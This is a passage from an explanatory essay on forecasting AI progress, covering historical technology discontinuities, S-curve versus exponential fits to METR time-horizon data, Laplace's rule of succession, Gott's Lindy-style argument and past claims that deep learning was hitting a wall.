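AI Impacts also studied how common sudden progress is in technology generally. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the group gathered suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly and examined 38 trends in 21 areas. It measured each jump by how many years earlier a result came than the past trend predicted. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early. The group counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large.

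The researchers found 88 jumps in 20 of the trends, 39 of them large. Many of these came from sparse or noisy data, so they also judged which ones clearly broke with the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and clear. These include the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, these counts are at best an upper limit for technology in general.

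An event can transform a field without standing out much on a graph. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, which transformed image recognition, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier contest results, though those results covered just two years.

Changes in the rate of progress may be more relevant to AI than single jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until researchers discovered a new family of materials in 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that.

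Grace also explains how a jump can come from steady progress. The Wright brothers' first airplane was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not fly far. Airplanes gained speed and range for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When one could finally fly the whole way, it crossed four times as fast as the fastest liner. The jump was predictable from the progress of airplanes, but not from earlier Atlantic records.

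Fast progress can end just as abruptly. According to Grace, the height of the tallest structures rose from 5 to 13 meters over seven thousand years, and then Egyptian builders reached 146.5 meters in about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, never filled its cargo holds, and nobody built a larger ship for some forty years.

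### Would experts see a breakthrough coming?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would be no clear signal to everyone that it was time to act. One of his reasons is that important developments often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the scientists closest to them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

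These cases are less impressive on a closer look. Wright made his forecast just before the brothers' method improved. Their second glider had flown worse than their first that year, but they then built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing designs and corrected the errors in the figures they had relied on. Fermi's 90% estimate left a 10% chance that he was wrong, and events with a 10% chance happen fairly often.

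The larger problem is that Yudkowsky chose cases in which the breakthrough came. To learn anything from experts' doubts, we also need to know how often experts doubt technologies that are not about to arrive. Suppose people hope for 100 technologies, five of which will arrive within five years, and experts call four of those five distant, along with 90 of the other 95. Then four of the 94 technologies they call distant will arrive within five years. That is 4.3%, compared with the 5% we would have estimated without asking any experts. If experts are this poor at telling which technologies are close, their doubts should neither reassure nor alarm us much.

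In plenty of other cases, slow gains have stayed slow. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to customers. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released. Anyone who has called fusion distant in the past seventy years has been right so far. AI also had a long run of optimists who were wrong, including Simon, with his ten-year prediction for chess.

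Supersonic passenger travel failed in a different way, because engineers had made it work. Concorde began flying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976 and stopped in 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. Concorde burned too much fuel to be affordable for most travelers, and its noise kept it off most routes over land. AI Impacts found that the airspeed record rose by 16 mph a year until 1956 and then by 129 mph a year. No piloted jet has beaten the record set in 1976.

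A weaker form of Yudkowsky's argument still holds. Experts' doubts do not rule out a breakthrough within a few years, so it would be unwise to wait for them to agree before preparing for one. The argument gives no reason to think that a breakthrough is close.

A long period of slow progress is still some evidence that a problem is hard, so we should expect a longer wait than if nobody had tried to solve it. How much longer depends on why progress was slow. In 2010 the reasons included a shortage of suitable chips and labeled images, both of which were becoming much easier to get. For Concorde, one obstacle was the cost of fuel, which cheaper chips would not have lowered.

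If test scores stayed flat in a future plateau while developers kept adding chips and trying new methods, progress could resume quickly, much as the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall faster in 2026 after four slow years. If investment and research shrank, a quick recovery would be less likely, although a discovery in another industry could still bring one about.

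## Do growth curves from other technologies show when AI will level off?

No exponential growth lasts forever. People who expect a plateau often argue that every exponential is therefore really the first part of an S-curve, and that AI will level off too. In an epidemic, the standard example, each infected person infects several others and cases multiply, until too few people are left to infect and the curve flattens. AI also depends on finite resources, such as chips, electricity and money, so its growth has to end eventually.

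The S-curve argument doesn't establish when AI progress will flatten, or at what level. AI could level off next year, slightly above what models can do today, or decades from now, far above human ability. An S-curve is therefore reassuring only if its ceiling is low enough. Chess programs, for example, can't improve beyond perfect play, but they passed the world champion while still well short of that limit.

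### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

*y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when the curve is at half its ceiling and rising fastest. The curve rises at a rate of *ky*(1 − *y*/*L*). While *y* is tiny compared with *L*, the part in brackets is almost 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As *y* approaches *L*, that part falls to zero and growth stops.

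The ceiling on a logistic curve has hardly any effect early on. The curve lies below the exponential it first resembled by a fraction 1/(2ⁿ + 1), where *n* is the number of doublings left before the midpoint. The gap is about 6% four doublings before the midpoint, 20% two doublings before it and 50% at the midpoint.

Measurement error in AI data is often larger than this. METR (2026) warned that its time-horizon estimates had usually been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for recent models. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the time horizon doubles every four to seven months, a logistic curve would not fall 20% below the exponential until 8 to 14 months before its midpoint, and errors this large would easily hide that gap.

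Better data would not always help predict a curve's ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then begins to slow. Even unlimited perfect measurements taken before that point would fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well.

Sandberg and colleagues also found that when people fit S-curves to early data, the estimated midpoint tends to be close to the present and the ceiling about twice the current level. Since the 1950s, for example, forecasters have repeatedly predicted that world oil production was about to peak, but it kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote about it a year later, there had been at least ten times as many cases.

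### A forecast that AI had passed its midpoint

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but found a midpoint far in the future.

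The result depends heavily on how one measures the gap between curve and data. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the time horizon itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 in METR's data, and METR reports 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. A 50% error on GPT-5 therefore counts more than a thousand times as much as a 50% error on GPT-4, so the last few models largely determine the curve. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so the same percentage error counts equally for every model. That is better for estimating a long-run trend, but it could obscure a recent slowdown.

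Ge and colleagues measured an error of 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they chose the logistic curve to make this error small and METR did not choose its exponential that way. They also tested each curve on the data they had used to fit it.

Their second model is more interesting because it includes a cause. It multiplies two abilities:

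horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without being trained to reason step by step, and "reasoning" is what that training adds, so the reasoning term is zero for models without it. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and the constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set the scale. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability had passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, base models began improving more slowly because making them larger had become too expensive, but the overall trend continued because of reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024.

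New models soon passed the ceiling of the simple logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint of this one. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling must therefore be less than about twice GPT-5's horizon, or roughly four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published seven weeks before the paper, was already slightly higher than that, though its error range was very wide. Eleven days after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the exact figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long, but even the bottom of the interval is above the curve's ceiling.

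The two-part model is harder to reject, because until July 2026 it predicted about the same horizons as METR's exponential. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onward, it would have been about six hours in June 2026. Reasoning would then have been halfway to its limit, so if base ability had nearly levelled off, the overall ceiling would have been about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had already roughly reached 12 hours in February. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The slowdown in base models does not seem to have lasted either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen much faster since early that year.

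METR ended the original series with that model, so nobody can check the later part of the forecast against the same tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse at tasks requiring judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons in real work are far shorter and growing more slowly. If so, the curve for useful work may have a different shape from METR's, but it would still be rising.

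Ge and colleagues were right that the data could not settle the matter. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results and found that they matched the past about equally well. Models would handle month-long tasks around September 2028 if growth is exponential and around November 2027 if it is accelerating, but they would almost never do so if it follows an S-curve. METR defends its exponential partly by saying that growth shows no sign of slowing, but that would probably also be true shortly before a slowdown. Its better reason is that small changes in the data would give a logistic curve a very different ceiling. This is a reason to distrust any estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence against a ceiling nearby.

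Ge and colleagues were also right that the trend depends on new breakthroughs. Anyone who extends METR's line is in effect predicting that developers will keep finding improvements as important as reasoning, and the line is no evidence of what those will be. Ge and colleagues never claimed to have ruled out continued exponential growth, although they gave their paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

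### Solar power, birth rates and aircraft

Scott Alexander answered the paper in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that every exponential ends but points out that it need not end just when somebody is analyzing it.

One of his examples is solar power. He misnames the forecaster, which was the International Energy Agency (IEA), but he is right about its record. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected that annual installations would stay about the same. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the agency's baseline that year had annual installations falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035. Installations exceeded 600 GW in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global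 solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to stay at or below 125 GW through 2024, but PV Tech reports that the industry installed about 135 GW in 2020, during the pandemic.

Half a year after Alexander's post, annual solar installations seem to have stopped growing. Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) reports that the IEA expects them to fall from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, the first drop in over a decade, and to recover only to about the 2025 level by 2030. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to China, where developers now must sell their power through competitive auctions instead of receiving fixed payments. Many countries also have more solar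 power at midday than they can use.

The forecasters who kept predicting that annual solar additions would level off may finally be right, but at about seven times the level in the 2018 baseline. The main cause was a change in Chinese electricity policy, which nobody could have found by studying the curve. Although the amount the world adds each year has stopped growing, this year's additions will still increase total solar capacity by about a fifth.

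Alexander's other example of premature forecasts is birth rates. In countries where they were falling, the United Nations kept predicting that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at about the same pace. He writes that the decline may have ended in South Korea in 2025 but continues in Colombia and Chile.

He also includes a trend that did stop, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engine technology, each of which improved until it approached its limit and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and no country has wanted a faster successor enough to pay for it. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967.

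These cases show that people can predict a plateau too early for many years in a row, but not how common that is, because Alexander chose them for being spectacular mistakes. Any long trend also makes its doubters look foolish. Suppose a trend continues for 19 years and stops in the 20th. Someone who predicts every year that it will continue is right 19 times, while a sceptic who predicts every year that it will stop is right only once, even though neither of them knew when the trend would stop.

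Alexander advises understanding the process behind a trend or, if that is impossible, expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. He thinks people who predict a stall should have to explain why. That is fair, but people who expect growth to continue should also explain what will drive it.

### How one S-curve can follow another

Steady growth does not require any single method to keep improving. Suppose each new method follows an S-curve that eventually makes AI ten times more capable, and a new one takes off every two years, just as the previous one levels off. Overall capability then grows about tenfold every two years. If the next method fails to appear, growth will slow as the current one reaches its ceiling, but the growth curve up to that point will look the same as it would if another method were coming.

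Ge and colleagues proved a related result about several technologies whose effects multiply and whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time. With three technologies, total ability at first grows like e^(3*x*), where *x* is time. Growth slows to roughly e^(2*x*) after the first technology passes its midpoint and e^*x* after the second does, and ability levels off after the third. A fixed set of technologies therefore gives slower and slower growth. METR's time horizons have instead grown faster, doubling about every seven months over the long run but about every four months more recently. That suggests something new was added along the way, as reasoning was.

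New methods can take decades to restart growth. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production in the United States would peak around 1970. It did, and then stayed below that peak for almost half a century, until shale drilling took it to new highs in 2018. A forecast based on the S-curve would have held for decades before it failed. AI could stall because researchers run out of good ideas or, as with the airspeed record, because the next step costs too much.

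### Choosing a fair comparison

People can choose a comparison that supports what they already expect from AI. Those who expect it to stall can point to airliners, which have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, and those who expect it to keep improving can point to computer chips. But both technologies have leveled off on some measures and improved on others. Flying has become much cheaper and safer since the 1960s. Processor clock speeds, which measure how many steps a chip takes each second, rose more than a hundredfold between 1989 and 2004 but have not doubled since, mainly because faster chips produce more heat than manufacturers can easily remove. Computers still became more powerful because manufacturers put more processors on each chip.

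A fairer method would be to decide first what makes a technology similar to AI, then collect every case that qualifies, and then look at how each one turned out. This is hard because people mostly remember the famous cases. They would probably miss a technology that grew quickly for five years and then faded, or one that kept growing after an obscure forecaster said it would stop.

People also match growth curves by shape without checking whether the causes are similar, but the shape depends partly on the units. The same AI progress can look exponential when measured in hours of human work, linear in the logarithm of those hours, and S-shaped in the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from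 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend in the horizon. But an hour of task length is not a fixed amount of ability the way a gigawatt is a fixed amount of power, so a similar curve for solar panels is weak evidence about AI.

A comparison is much more informative when we know what limits the growth. Suppose each person with a disease would infect three others if nobody were immune. In a simple model where everyone mixes at random, infections begin to decline once 1 − 1/3, or two thirds, of the population is immune. Because this figure comes from knowing how the disease spreads, we could calculate it while the case curve still looked exponential. But the calculation depends on how many people each case would infect, which is very uncertain early in a new epidemic.

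Nobody knows of a comparable limit on general ability in AI. Some inputs do have limits we can estimate, and money is the clearest. Spending on training has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If a training run cost $1 billion today, one would cost more than $500 billion in five years at that rate, and very few investors could pay for it. The comparison with airspeed is useful here because expense would be the cause in both cases. How much AI slowed would depend on how far cheaper chips and better algorithms could make up for the slower growth in spending.

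## How much should the length of a slow or fast period change a forecast?

AI researchers have been trying since 1956 to build a machine as capable as a person, and nobody has succeeded. Yet AI has improved quickly since about 2012. Some people take the long failure as a sign that human-level AI is far off, and others take the recent progress as a sign that it will continue. Both groups use the length of a period to predict what comes next. Probability theory has simple rules for doing this without any knowledge of AI, but the answers depend heavily on when one starts counting and what one counts.

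### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, works equally well for a series of failures. Suppose that every attempt at something has the same unknown probability *p* of success and that, before the first attempt, all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which averages out at 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). So once we have seen *n* failures, the chance of *m* more is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is

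*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After one failure, the next attempt has a one in three chance of success. After 98 failures, it has a one in 100 chance.

We can use the arrival of human-level AI as an illustration. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, defined this as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. If each year without it counts as a failed attempt, Laplace's rule gives these chances of success in the next ten years:

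| What counts as an attempt | Failures so far | Attempts in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1945 (early digital computers) | 81 | 10 | 11% |
| A year since 1956 (AI becomes a field) | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A year since 2000 (computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable) | 26 | 10 | 27% |
| A year since 2012 (neural networks take off) | 14 | 10 | 40% |
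| A doubling of training compute since 1956 | 64 | 20 | 24% |

The last row assumes, as historical data suggest, that training compute doubled every 21 months until 2010 and every six months since. It also assumes that the recent pace will continue, which is generous because 20 more doublings in ten years would be a millionfold increase. If spending stopped growing and only the chips improved, at their recent rate of 49% a year, compute would double about six times in ten years and the chance would fall to 8%.

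So the same history supports estimates from 8% to 40%. Counting in months instead of years since 1956 gives 12.5%, so the size of the steps hardly matters by now. The start date and the choice between counting time and counting computing power matter much more.

Davidson suggests starting at a point before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterward. That test is sensible, but people can disagree about which date meets it. Someone who thinks computers before 2012 were hopelessly weak will start in 2012, while someone else could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. Starting in 5000 BC gives a chance of about 0.1%. Davidson replies that ancient years should count for less because so little changed in them. If we weight each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956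 count as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance is 3% to 5%.

### Davidson's 2021 estimate

Laplace's rule also starts out too optimistic, which is a worse problem than the choice of start date. In 1956, it would have given the founders of AI a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, because it treats a success rate of 90% as no less likely than one of 1%. Anyone who knows how long ambitious research usually takes would start with lower odds. A few decades of failure only partly correct this optimism, so later forecasts are too optimistic as well.

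Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower chance for the first attempt, 1/*N*. In the simplest version of his method, the chance of success in the next *m* attempts after *n* failures becomes

*m* / (*n* + *m* + *N* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Using a larger *N* has the same effect as starting the record with *N* − 2 failures.

To choose *N*, he looked at several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the bias from listing only successes. He estimated a yearly chance of less than 1/130 from technologies that transform work and society. Mathematicians had resolved notable conjectures at about 1/170 a year, though he thought this the least relevant comparison. He settled on 1/300 for AI, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all of the arguments behind it fairly weak.

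A first-year chance of 1/300, followed by 64 failed years by the end of 2020, gives a 4% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule would have given 20%. Davidson also tried counting percentage increases in other quantities as attempts, instead of years. Using the total work done by AI researchers gave 8%, and using the computing power of the largest training run gave about 15%, because both were growing unusually fast. He gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on the possibility that human-level AI can't be built. His overall estimate was 8%, and he thought anything from 1% to 18% was reasonable.

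These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately ignored everything AI systems could do. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had succeeded yet. He calculated that if human-level AI had still not arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. His method therefore counts years in which AI became far more capable as further failures. He recognized this limitation and offered the estimate as a starting point, to which people should add what they know about the technology.

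His assumptions about spending are also out of date. He considered a cautious figure of $100 million and an aggressive one of $100 billion for the largest training run by 2036. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. If spending then grew 3.5-fold a year, in line with the recent trend, developers reached the cautious figure within three years.

The report's most useful finding is that a long run of failures counts heavily against a person who expected quick success but adds very little to a sceptic's case. Someone who thought in 1956 that the yearly chance of success was 1/100 should have lowered it to 1/170 after 70 failures. Someone who began at 1/1000 should have lowered it only to 1/1070, because 70 years of failure are hardly surprising to someone who expects the problem to take many centuries. To justify an extremely low estimate today, a sceptic needs some other reason to think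 the problem is that hard.

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, called the method useless because nothing in AI research corresponds to a "first trial" with a definite chance of success. AI research isn't a series of random trials, but Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about fifty years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of those from the simple model. The two agreed partly because neither included any information about how many steps were left. The simple model is therefore reasonable only for a forecaster who doesn't know how much work remains.

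### Lindy's law and Gott's argument

People use similar reasoning to predict how long a trend will last. According to Lindy's law, the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. The law is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians used to meet. In 1964 the writer Albert Goldman described their belief that a comedian has a limited stock of material, so appearing on television too often uses it up and ends a career early. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot later used the name for nearly the opposite idea, that a person who has produced a lot so far will on average produce as much again.

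The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at a version of the law in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. As he explains in *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997), he had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he assumed that he was seeing the wall at a random moment in its life. That gave a 50% chance that the moment fell in the middle half of its life. At the start of that half, the wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, and he published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

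Gott's argument implies that something that has lasted *a* years has a *b*/(*a* + *b*) chance of ending within the next *b* years. Laplace's rule gives practically the same answer if we divide time into very short steps, because the extra 1 in its denominator stops mattering.

Scott Alexander applied this to AI in his Astral Codex Ten post on S-curves. He dated the current trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote, so its chance of ending within another two years was 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The arithmetic is right, but he also wrote that such a trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. Seven years is the median remaining time, meaning the trend is as likely to end sooner as later, and the average is infinite.

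The trend's average remaining time grows without limit as we include longer futures, because the chance of survival falls so slowly. The trend has a one in ten chance of lasting at least another 63 years and a one in 100 chance of lasting at least another 693. If we cap the remaining time at 63 years, the average is 16 years. If we cap it at 693, the average is 32, and each further tenfold increase in the maximum total lifetime adds another 16.

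The forecast depends on whether the median or the average remaining time equals the present age. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that either can equal it, but they can't always both do so. If the average were seven years, the chance of surviving another *b* years would be (7/(7 + *b*))². The chance of ending within two years would then be about 40% instead of 22%, and the median remaining time would be 2.9 years. Alexander's 22% depends on the median version, and he used the word "median" elsewhere in the post.

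His start date is also disputable. If the trend began in 2012, its chance of ending within two years was about one in eight. If we count only the faster growth since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the chance was 55%. These answers could all be reasonable because they concern different trends. Progress could slow from the pace of the last two years without ending the longer trend.

### Why the rule misses turning points

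Suppose someone had applied Gott's rule in 2012, just before neural networks took off. AI had been progressing slowly for 56 years, so the rule gave a 15% chance of the slow period ending within ten years and an even chance of it lasting past 2068. In 2013, with the fast period one year old, the rule gave a 50% chance of that period ending within a year. At the end of 2026, with the fast period 14 years old, it gives a 58% chance of at least ten more fast years, so it now favors continued fast progress just as it favored continued slow progress in 2012.

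This doesn't refute the rule, since events with a 15% chance do happen. But the rule would have given the same 15% for any field that had been slow for 56 years, whether or not anything was about to change. In AI, the shortage of suitable chips and labeled images was easing, and a forecaster who knew this had good reason to estimate more than 15%.

Gott's own tests make the rule look more useful than it is. For the 44 plays running in New York on the day his *Nature* paper came out, he predicted with 95% confidence that each would stay open for another 1/39 to 39 times as long as it had already run. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within those limits. But the limits are so wide that the predictions would have been hard to get wrong. For a seven-year-old trend, they would range from about two more months to 273 more years.

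Ord also shows that such guesses can be right on average and still be poor. If we predicted each year that everyone would live as long again as they already had, half of our predictions would be too low and half too high, but we would expect five-year-olds to die at ten and 80-year-olds to reach 160. Similarly, the same rule will be too pessimistic about a long trend soon after it begins and too optimistic shortly before it ends.

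The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. By Gott's rule, she has a 50% chance of reaching 100 and a one in three chance of reaching 150. Caves argues that Gott confused knowing only that something is in progress with also knowing its age. In the first case, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. In the second, we should take what we already believed about how long such things last and rule out lifetimes shorter than its current age.

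Caves offered Gott a bet on each of six dogs, all more than ten years old. He would stake $1,000 at two to one in Gott's favor that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that he didn't make bets and that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from Caves's full list of 24. All six dogs had died by the time Caves returned to the subject in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008).

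Gott admits that his rule has some exceptions. A wedding guest can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there to see it begin. People may not be asking about AI at a random time either, since few asked how long progress would last when it was slow, and many ask now because it has become so fast. According to a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, if the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially until human-level AI arrives, half of them will live during the last doubling before it arrives. But people could have said the same during any earlier boom, and the growth could also end because interest collapses.

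### When causes are a better guide

Laplace knew that his answer about the sun was far too cautious for anyone who understands why it rises. Caves proposes using Gott's rule only when we can't identify any time scale in the process. His example is the Chicago White Sox, who by 1996 had not won the World Series for 79 years. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of the 30 clubs were equally likely to win each year, the chance would be 26%, and players and managers change often enough to make a very old drought a poor guide. The White Sox won in 2005, and although one win proves little, the reasoning was sound before it happened.

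Some of the causes of AI progress do have a time scale. For example, the rapid growth in spending on training will end when investors can't pay for more, no matter how long the growth has lasted. Here the comedians' original belief is a better model than Mandelbrot's law, because the growth is using up a limited supply of money and each additional year brings the limit closer.

Ord's mathematics supports this distinction. Lindy's law can hold even when a thing is not becoming more robust. A radioactive atom of an unknown kind has a constant chance of decaying each minute, but the longer it survives, the more likely it is to be one of the more stable kinds, so our estimate of its remaining life rises. The law can also hold when the risk grows steadily, as long as we are uncertain enough about its size. It fails when the risk grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. A cost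 that multiplies every year while budgets grow much more slowly could create a risk of that kind.

Direct measurements are another reason to set elapsed time aside. Davidson says his method is of little use when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as we can with the number of transistors on a chip. Measurements of AI are less straightforward, but they contain far more information than the number of years since 1956.

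Nobody has a similar measurement of how long researchers will keep finding improvements as important as reasoning, so Lindy's law is a reasonable default for that part of the forecast. If we date the run of major improvements from 2012, the law gives it about a 7% chance of ending within a year, a 42% chance of ending within ten years and a 22% chance of lasting at least another fifty.

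## How have recent claims that AI had hit a wall turned out?

Several people have already claimed that AI's recent run of improvements was ending. In March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Researchers had found that these networks predicted text better as they grew, following formulas called scaling laws. Marcus objected that this pattern might not last, and that a model could predict words well without understanding them. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

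Three months later, Google's Minerva model solved about half of MATH, a benchmark of problems from high school mathematics competitions, up from a best score of about 7% the year before. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Marcus was right that models would keep inventing facts, and he has since argued that models that use ordinary programs for calculations show his advice was right. That may be so, but those models are also part of the progress his title seemed to rule out.

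### Disappointment in 2024 and 2025

The next claims rested on better evidence. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had leveled off. People took this seriously because he had long been one of the strongest believers in bigger models. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that leaks to the press pointed to the same trend at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

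CFG accepted that pretraining had slowed but thought it was too early to expect slow progress overall. OpenAI's o1 had just shown that a model could give better answers by working on each question for longer. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 90% of the time. It will solve the whole problem only 35% of the time. If it checks its work and corrects half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 95% of the time and solves the whole problem 60% of the time, even though its first guesses are no better. CFG also expected progress to become less even across the industry, because each company would have to work out the new methods for itself.

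OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model, but many users could not see what the extra size had achieved. GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence", while Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. Even Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who takes the possibility of very fast progress seriously, came to expect such progress somewhat later than he had before.

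GPT-5 disappointed people partly because it arrived four months after o3, so they compared it with a model that was already much better than GPT-4.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case that AI was slowing. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport (2025) argued that the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 had come from pretraining larger models on more text, and that this approach no longer produced such gains. Companies had therefore turned to post-training in the fall of 2024. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected post-training to bring better scores on particular tests and somewhat better products, but no more large leaps. He concluded that people could safely ignore technology executives' more extravagant claims for now and attend to things that mattered more in their lives.

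### What was right about these claims

Outsiders could not check any of this until November 2026, when Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. The figures mostly bear out the 2024 reports. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so Sutskever and Newport had described OpenAI's base models correctly.

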